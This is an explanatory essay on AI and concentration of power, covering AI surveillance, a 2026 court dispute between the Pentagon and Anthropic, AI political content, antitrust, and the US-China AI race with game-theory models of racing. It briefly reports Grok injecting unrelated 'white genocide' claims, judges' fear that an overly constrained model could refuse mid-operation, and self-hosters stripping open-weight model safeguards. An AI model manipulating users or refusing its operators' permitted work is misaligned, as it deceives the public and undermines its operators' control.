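Surveillance used to require a very large staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. At that rate the United States would need about 1.9 million. Anyone involved could also refuse to take part or tell a journalist, as Edward Snowden did in 2013 when he revealed how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting.

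AI could do most of the work of monitoring a government's critics. The government would collect records such as messages, camera footage and phone locations. Models would then combine the records into a profile of each person and pick out those who organise protests or talk to reporters, and officials would decide what to do about them. Much of the data is already for sale, and US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The Chinese state already uses AI to monitor its population, which shows that the later steps are technically possible.

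Whether surveillance leads to repression depends mainly on the checks that stop a government from using people's profiles to punish them. Independent courts can throw out a case, and legislators can ban a programme. But these checks work poorly against secret surveillance, and people who think the government is watching may stop criticising it before anyone is punished.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

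Cases about who decides how a government may use AI came before two US courts in 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a mostly undisputed account of the facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the "all lawful uses" wording.

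Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He said that if the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply its models without the restrictions.

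Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's position. Anthropic considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and it believed mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Department of War denied wanting either the weapons or the surveillance. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass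 surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal.

Anthropic defended its restriction on surveillance by saying that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to use AI only lawfully would rule out illegal surveillance, but it might not rule out these new kinds. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location data on millions of people, far more than it could ever have read before, and have a model read it all.

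The strongest argument for the department is about who should decide how the military uses AI. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but have no such power over Amodei. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in operational decisions and wanted only to exclude two broad categories of use.

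On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The department had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a deployed model or see the military's prompts. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

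A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled differently on a parallel designation under another law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), two of the three judges found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. They worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. A model could do this because of its training, without anyone at Anthropic interfering, so Lin's finding about remote access does not fully address their concern.

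Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

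The documents confirm that the department refused a contractual ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and threatened severe penalties to get its way. None of this establishes that it used Claude for that purpose or planned to. The documents also show that the ban could have done little by itself, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and would probably have learned of a violation only from a whistleblower or the press.

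### AI-made content and public debate

AI has made it cheap to produce political messages, including fake recordings of real people. A campaign or foreign government can write thousands of versions of a message, aim each at a different kind of voter and keep the ones that work. If enough voters believe false claims, they may choose candidates they would otherwise have rejected. It also becomes harder to hold officials to account if voters stop believing anything.

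In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Biden won anyway, as a write-in candidate. Bengio and colleagues found that, in experiments, AI-written content can be about as effective as human writing at changing people's beliefs. They also found that its use for manipulation in the real world is documented but not yet widespread.

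The hardest step to show is that exposure to a message changes an election result. People in an experiment read the message because the researchers ask them to, while voters can ignore it, also hear from the other side, and in many cases have already made up their minds. But a few changed votes can decide a close election, and it is hard to tell afterwards which message changed them.

If hundreds of millions of people take their political questions to a few AI assistants, the companies that run them can influence opinion without publishing anything false, by changing which facts the assistants mention. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed because the answers were absurd, and a subtler change could have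 lasted much longer. Competition helps people detect such changes only if they compare answers from different assistants.

### More competitors or fewer

Policymakers who worry about both safety and democracy face a dilemma, because having more competitors leaves each with less power but can also push them to hurry. Suppose a developer wants one more month to test a model, and each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a comparable model in that month. The chance that at least one rival releases first is 19 percent with two rivals and 65 percent with ten.

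Fewer competitors can coordinate more easily. If three developers want to verify one another's compliance with a pause, three pairs of companies have to trust each other, compared with 66 pairs among twelve developers. But three companies that can agree on a pause could also agree on prices or on which laws to oppose.

Competition between suppliers also affects the balance of power between companies and the state, as the Anthropic dispute shows. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he had other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If Anthropic had been the only company with a suitable model, its refusal would have been much harder to overcome, and it would have had something close to the veto that Hegseth accused it of seeking. Someone who mainly fears powerful companies should therefore want many suppliers, while someone who mainly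 fears the state has a reason to want suppliers that the state cannot easily replace. However, a single supplier is also a single target for government pressure.

A rule that binds every developer can ease the dilemma. If all must complete the same tests before release, a company loses less by being careful, however many rivals it has. The government can then preserve competition without relying on companies to restrain themselves. Such a rule also adds to concentration, because a large company can pay for tests and lawyers more easily than a small one. Legislators can limit this effect by applying the rule only to developers above a certain level of revenue or training compute. Enforcement still gets harder as the number of developers grows, and a national rule does not bind foreign ones.

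Governments could also allow developers to share safety research and incident reports while prohibiting any discussion of prices. They could let a few companies train the largest models but require them to sell access on equal terms, so that thousands of others can build products. This would spread the economic benefits more widely, although those few companies would still decide how the underlying models behave.

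### National champions and antitrust

Governments can use antitrust law to limit concentration, but some people oppose using it against leading technology companies because of rivalry with China. They regard these companies as national champions, large domestic firms that a country should support, or at least leave alone, so that they can compete abroad. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. His prepared answer to any proposal to break up Facebook was that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies.

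One argument against breaking up large technology companies is that doing so could slow AI development in the US. Amazon can afford its data centres because it is enormous, and several smaller companies with the same total revenue might each be unable to finance a frontier data centre. A breakup could also separate researchers from the data and chips they use. If this slowed US developers by a few months, Chinese developers could close much of the gap.

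The counterargument is that countries innovate because companies compete. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, released ChatGPT. Anthropic, now another leader, was founded only in 2021. Protecting the largest company of 2017 might have made it harder for either newcomer to catch up. China does not rely on one champion either, and in 2021 its regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position.

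An older antitrust case also did not cause the United States to lose its technological lead. In 1956 the US government settled a case against AT&T, the telephone monopoly, on terms that made it license its existing patents, mostly free of charge. These included patents on the transistor, which other companies used to build the semiconductor industry. Military orders also helped early chipmakers a great deal, so the industry's growth was not due to antitrust alone.

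The evidence partly supports both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook larger companies, but with billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Frontier AI seems to need very large amounts of capital, which is an argument against breaking up the companies that supply it. That argument does not justify letting those companies buy every promising rival or tie customers to their own models with exclusive contracts, because banning these practices would do little to reduce their scale.

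Antitrust action can restrain a dominant company, but the case against Google's search business took almost five years to produce remedies. The US government sued in October 2020, and a federal judge found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but barred exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini AI app. ChatGPT was released while the case was under way. Leads in AI last months, so a ban on harmful contracts or mergers is likely to help more if it comes before a company dominates the market.

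### Government control of frontier AI

Some advocates of beating China in AI want the US government to play a much larger part in developing it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A government could nationalise the leading developers, merge their work into one project, or leave them in private hands and direct their work.

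Centralising AI development in a single project could reduce commercial haste, because the project would not have to release a model early to keep its customers. It could also protect its work from spies more easily than several companies could, and elected officials would be in charge instead of executives. These would be good reasons to centralise if market competition were the main danger.

The project could make power concentration much worse, though. Its leaders would have exclusive access to the best models, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe. No competing US developer could check their claims or offer Congress a comparable model. Staff who objected to an order could not take their skills to a rival, and no company could refuse a contract as Anthropic did. A government that earned its revenue from its own AI would also depend less on taxpayers,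 the situation Drago and Laine fear.

Secrecy would weaken the remaining checks. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn its details until he became president in April 1945. The project did not end in dictatorship, and Congress put atomic energy under civilian control the following year. But a sufficiently capable AI system could help collect taxes, read citizens' messages and replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, none of which an atomic bomb can do.

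A government can gain much of this power without owning a developer. If Hegseth had successfully used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic's shareholders would still have owned the company, but it would have lost its say over two of the most sensitive uses of its models. Anyone designing a national project would therefore need to decide who besides the president could inspect the models, see how officials used them and stop an unlawful order. These safeguards would slow the project, and an administration that had centralised AI to beat a rival would be under pressure to leave them out.

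## The threat from rival nations' AI programmes

An administration that centralised AI to beat a rival would have to believe that the rival could do serious harm with better models. People who warn about China's AI programme may mean any of three harms. China could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all other countries. It could gain a military, cyber or intelligence edge that falls far short of domination. Or Chinese companies could win markets and shape the technical standards that everyone else must follow.

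Public statements often combine the economic and military threats. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the White House's claim, at the opening of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, that the country with the biggest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". But each claim needs its own evidence. If a Brazilian bank switches to a cheap Chinese model, China's market position improves, but China is no closer to being able to disarm the United States.

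### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, finds four claims in the usual argument for racing towards such an advantage: that AI could provide one, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States could get it soon enough to make racing worthwhile, and that racing would still be the best policy once rivals had reacted.

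Several things would have to happen before a better Chinese model led to Chinese domination. AI would have to speed up China's research so much that other countries could not catch up in time. Those countries would have to fail to steal or copy China's methods. China would have to turn the research into weapons, which takes factories and testing as well as ideas. The weapons would have to prevent the United States from retaliating with nuclear missiles, including those on submarines. And China's leaders would have to be willing to use the weapons or threaten to.

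If each of these five conditions has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 33 percent. Moderate disagreements about each condition can therefore lead to a tenfold difference in estimates of the danger.

The best-known case for taking the danger seriously is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year. The resulting superintelligence would then speed up weapons research. He cited the 1991 Gulf War as a precedent. In that war, a US-led coalition with technology he judged 20 to 30 years ahead defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground war. He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to stay ahead of China. He soon started a hedge fund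 that invests in chips, energy and data centres, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, so he now profits if people act on his advice.

Amodei made a related case in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagined powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and thought the Chinese Communist Party had the clearest path to using it for totalitarian rule. He also suggested that AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, the most obvious obstacle to domination, by helping a state find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. There is no public evidence that any of these methods would work well enough to make an attack safe.

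Mateusz doubts that even a huge advantage would let a country get its way, since the United States failed to do so in Vietnam and Afghanistan against much weaker opponents. Arbel and Tokson add that many nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to disable with a cyberattack. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin thinks the leader would have little time to exploit its position, because its rival might catch up within weeks or months unless the leader launched an all-out surprise attack with an untested system.

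### A military, cyber or intelligence edge

A rival nation can do a lot of damage without dominating other countries. Cyberattacks are the most direct way for a better model to cause harm, because the model can write the attack code itself. For an attack to succeed, the model has to be good at finding and exploiting security flaws, someone has to direct it at a target, and the target's defences have to fail.

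Chinese models already have some ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, two government bodies that test AI models, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with no active defenders. A full attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. On 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code it chose on the target. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

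Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. Because it is an open-weight model, criminals in any country can run it on their own machines, whatever the Chinese government wants. Users who host such a model themselves can also bypass its safeguards, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes of a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). This danger depends on what the model can do, not on how far it trails the best US models. If open-weight models are four months behind, attackers can download a model with a new ability about four months after that ability first appears in a US model.

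In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Biology raises a similar concern. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, states that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test on which humans averaged 22.6 percent. A good score does not show that a model's user could make a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory skill.

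Armed forces gain less from a small lead because they adopt new models slowly. Graylin writes that certifying a model for classified US military use can take more than a year, and mentions reports that US planners used a 20-month-old Claude model for operations against Iran. If those reports are right, a four-month lead in models matters less than how quickly each side can approve them and train people to use them. According to 虎嗅网, the think tank judged leading Chinese models good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but found that high energy use and slow responses had kept China's military from deploying them widely.

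Arbel and Tokson quote Hegseth's view that "speed wins" and that the US military risks more by moving too slowly than by accepting "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. That judgement makes more sense for approving existing models than for building new ones, because the military loses the most time on approval.

Intelligence agencies might benefit sooner. They often hold more stolen or intercepted material than their staff can read, and a model a few months behind the best could still sort through it. For this to help, the model would have to pick out the important items without inventing any, and an official would have to act on them. Little public evidence exists about how well either country's agencies do this.

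### Markets and standards

A company with a good, cheap model attracts developers, who build products on it. If switching is expensive, they stay, and the company can also sell them cloud computing or chips. Engineers tend to write technical standards around the tools they already use. This does harm when US companies lose profits, or when Beijing uses other countries' dependence to pressure them.

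Good evidence supports the early steps. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They were the largest model family on the site. Luong argues that wide use helps Chinese developers improve their models, which then attract more users. Low prices also help attract users. 虎嗅网 reports that some Chinese models cost as little as a seventeenth as much as comparable US models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service.

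These users may not be locked in. Airbnb could keep running its copy of Qwen if Alibaba withdrew the model, or switch to another. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models have few network effects. A social network becomes more useful as one's friends join, but a model works about as well however many people use it. Dependence on Chinese chips or data centres would be harder to escape, which is why David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American hardware and software.

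Widely used models can also spread political restrictions, as CAISI warned in 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. However, most of the harm from lost market share is the ordinary result of competition. It falls on US companies and their shareholders, while customers abroad get cheaper AI.

### What China is trying to do

China's 2017 AI plan, which set a goal of world leadership by 2030, first made US officials fear losing an AI race. The Chinese government's later plans concentrate on putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent of the relevant users and businesses to adopt AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer notes that the document never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that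 can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The initiative's most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with an ageing population.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, commits the country to "explore development paths" towards general AI, cautious wording that leaves the method open. The word "general" can mislead, because the Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose AI" and suggests broad usefulness more than a turning point in history. The plan also makes embodied AI, such as robots and self-driving cars, a target industry.

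China's actions mostly fit this account. Transformer found no concerted state attempt to pool the country's compute, which a government-led project to build superintelligence would need. According to Brookings, when the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that believed it was in a sprint for world domination would probably have imported as many chips as it could.

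Some Chinese developers aim at general AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, and the leaders of Zhipu AI have all talked about it. These companies do not wait for government instructions. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before they became famous in January 2025. But he accepts that the Chinese state can direct its companies when it sees an important national interest, and that it recently pushed some of them to make their models work well on Chinese chips.

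There are two reasons to be cautious about the claim that China prefers diffusion. First, Brookings suggests that China may be concentrating on cheap, widely used AI partly because it lacks the chips to do anything else. If so, its priorities could change once it had more. Second, a government is unlikely to disclose a secret military programme in a five-year plan, though it would be difficult to hide one that needed enormous data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* already includes a database of AI chip imports and a study of a large Huawei data centre, both based on public information.

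### How far behind is China?

Most estimates of the gap compare scores on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Stanford's AI Index, reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), gives the difference between the top models as a percentage. The analyst Nathan Lambert gave an overall judgement in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, after the release of that model.

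CAISI (2026) uses a method from educational testing, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fits these values to the actual results, then estimates when US models reached the level of the Chinese model being evaluated. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, which means it would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

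| Date | Source | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best at each time | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | Caixin Global | Best in the AI Index | 2.7 percent |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| July 2026 | Interconnects | Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |

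The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. Many public tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. On one mathematics benchmark, for example, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a software test that CAISI kept private so that no developer could prepare for it, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An average percentage gap across many easy tests can therefore make the two countries look closer than they are.

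Models also have different strengths. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that human judges preferred Kimi K3 to every US model for building the visible parts of websites. But it solved only about 39 percent of a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, while some US models solved nearly 90 percent.

Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier US one. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next US model above it, the next one below it, or a trend line, and each comparison gives a different lag. In May 2026, for example, Epoch AI put open-weight models four months behind closed ones, with an average gap of 8 points on its index.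 Epoch AI also reported that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months. Either progress had sped up by 2026 or the two methods give different answers.

A single launch can also give a misleading impression of the gap. Axios said in July that Kimi K3 had "just erased America's AI lead", but Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. These comparisons all exclude unreleased models. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist, thinks that US companies have stronger models in reserve and that the real gap may be growing, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

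The latest comparisons show a larger US lead. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' index, within three points of first place (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). By December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 (祁, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, 2026). Part of the change came from harder tests that the firm introduced in late October, and a Kimi model that had ranked fourth on the old version fell sharply on the new one. 祁, who works in China's AI industry, thinks the new tests are fairer because they include long software and research tasks. Ahmed puts China's possible lag at up to nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

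A US lead of four to nine months fits most of this evidence. A three-month delay that applied only to US companies would use up three quarters of a four-month lead but only a third of a nine-month lead.

The gap in compute is much wider. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Having less compute also means running fewer experiments, which can slow work on future models as well as the current one. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were improving but that serious bottlenecks remained.

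More compute does not guarantee a much better model, however. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that xAI used about 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Kimi scored only about 2 points lower on the index, a gap equal to roughly two months of progress. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference in compute. More efficient methods explain part of the result. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, may explain another part.

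US companies are also much richer. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to the Stanford report as cited by Caixin Global. Zhipu AI had revenue of $105 million in 2025, less than a tenth of what Anthropic took in during the first half of that year. Zhipu's market value in July 2026 was about $65 billion, roughly 4 percent of Anthropic's market value at IPO. Private investment figures understate Chinese spending, though, because they leave out government money and what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits.

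### Is there a finish line?

A small lead in AI matters a lot if the race has a finish line, and much less if it goes on indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI with electricity, cars and computers. The inventors of those technologies got rich, but every developed country soon had them and the balance of power hardly changed. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas a country with a slightly worse AI model still has AI.

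AI methods also spread quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 helped OpenAI's competitors simply by showing that the approach worked, so that they knew where to put their effort. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of copying more directly, by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A US company that advances quickly may therefore help its Chinese rivals advance too.

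Some technologies spread less easily. The machines that print the most advanced chips have remained beyond China's reach for years because they depend on specialised factories and skills that can't be downloaded. AI could also become harder to copy if access to compute mattered more, or if companies got better at preventing distillation. 祁 thinks companies are already getting better at preventing it and expects Chinese developers to have to rely more on their own methods.

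The main reply to the no-finish-line argument is that AI that can improve AI could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose China is four months behind and both countries' models improve at the same steady speed. If US models then become good enough to double the speed of research, the United States makes eight months' worth of ordinary progress in the four months before China's models reach that level. China's research then speeds up too, so China remains four months behind, but the gap in ability is twice as large as before. If research had become ten times as fast, the gap would be 40 months of ordinary progress.

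METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI suggests that the modest version of this is already under way. 祁 thinks it may partly explain the recent US lead. It could produce a decisive advantage if each improvement makes the next one easier, because the gap would keep growing. If improvements get harder to find, or progress has to wait for chips and electricity, the gap would shrink again. Arbel and Tokson expect the latter, and think that limits on electricity could favour China, which adds generating capacity much faster than the United States. No one has yet observed AI research running without people for long enough to settle the question.

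AI that improved itself fast enough to decide a race would also give people very little time to find out whether it was safe. Astral Codex Ten accuses some advocates of racing of inconsistency, because they treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises safety but as an all-or-nothing contest when someone proposes a delay.

### Can talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if no one was racing, because it makes caution look like losing. Countries that believed the description might start a real race and cut corners on safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little sign of China racing for a decisive advantage, and that the United States might provoke such a race by acting as if China were already racing.

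This could happen through what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one country builds up its strength out of fear and another sees a threat and does the same. In AI, this could lead to an attack as well as wasted money. Arbel and Tokson point out that a country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would have a reason to attack first, even if the expectation was wrong.

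The evidence that talk alone has this effect is thin. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 at which a Chinese participant said that the AI Action Plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. But that is one person's account, and China published its 2017 plan before most of the American talk began. The evidence that China reacts to US actions is better. Graylin thinks that US restrictions on chip sales clearly sped up China's efforts to make its own chips.

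The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows that misjudging a rival can be expensive. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence predicted that it would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. The predictions were based on what Soviet factories could produce, and Soviet leaders encouraged them by boasting. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States.

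People who want the United States to stay ahead can answer that China's abilities matter whatever its intentions. China's leaders could change their priorities in a week, while a US response that required new data centres would take years. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous even if its developer only wanted to sell subscriptions. These are good reasons to watch what China builds and to strengthen defences, but weaker reasons to launch an all-out project for superintelligence. Such a project could lead China's leaders to expect the United States to seek domination, and they may then abandon their present focus on practical uses.

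## What models and experiments show about racing

A competitor's best choice in a race depends on what its rivals do, and game theory is the mathematics of such choices. In most models of an AI race, researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, because a better outcome may require several competitors to change together.

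### Why competitors cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

- Capability, c, is how good the team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and μ.
- The safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). If the team wins, s is also the chance that its AI works safely, so the chance of disaster is 1 − s.
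- Enmity, e, is how much the team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest capability minus safety precautions (c − s) wins, so precautions slow a team down. When capability matters a lot (large μ), differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. When capability hardly matters (μ close to 0), the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

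In one case of the model, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this roughly described AI research at the time, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is d × s × e/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the extra risk in those cases reduces its expected payoff by d/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

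With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. A team that lowered its level to 0.74 would raise its chance of winning by two thirds of a percentage point, which is worth 0.005, but it would lose the same amount from the extra risk, so it has no reason to change.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. In the table, x is a team's capability and Δ is the top team's lead over the second. Safety levels cannot go above 1.

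| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

These formulas for the chance of disaster hold only while μ is small. If teams know nothing about capabilities and μ is at least en, the chance is zero. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is at least en − e + 1, the chance is (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n). If teams know everyone's capability and μ is at least e, the chance is the small-μ formula for that case plus (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n).

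With μ = 1.5, the chances of disaster are as follows:

| Race | Know nobody's capability | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams cut back on safety and the winner among five is rarely weak.

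One surprising result is that the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because that knowledge gives them reasons to cut safety. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader does the same when it sees a rival close behind.

The percentages mean little, because nobody has measured μ or e for real developers. The model also oversimplifies by assuming that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to its rivals, and that a team with an enmity of 1 considers a disaster no worse than losing, although the disaster might kill everyone, including that team.

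### Can competitors slow down without being forced?

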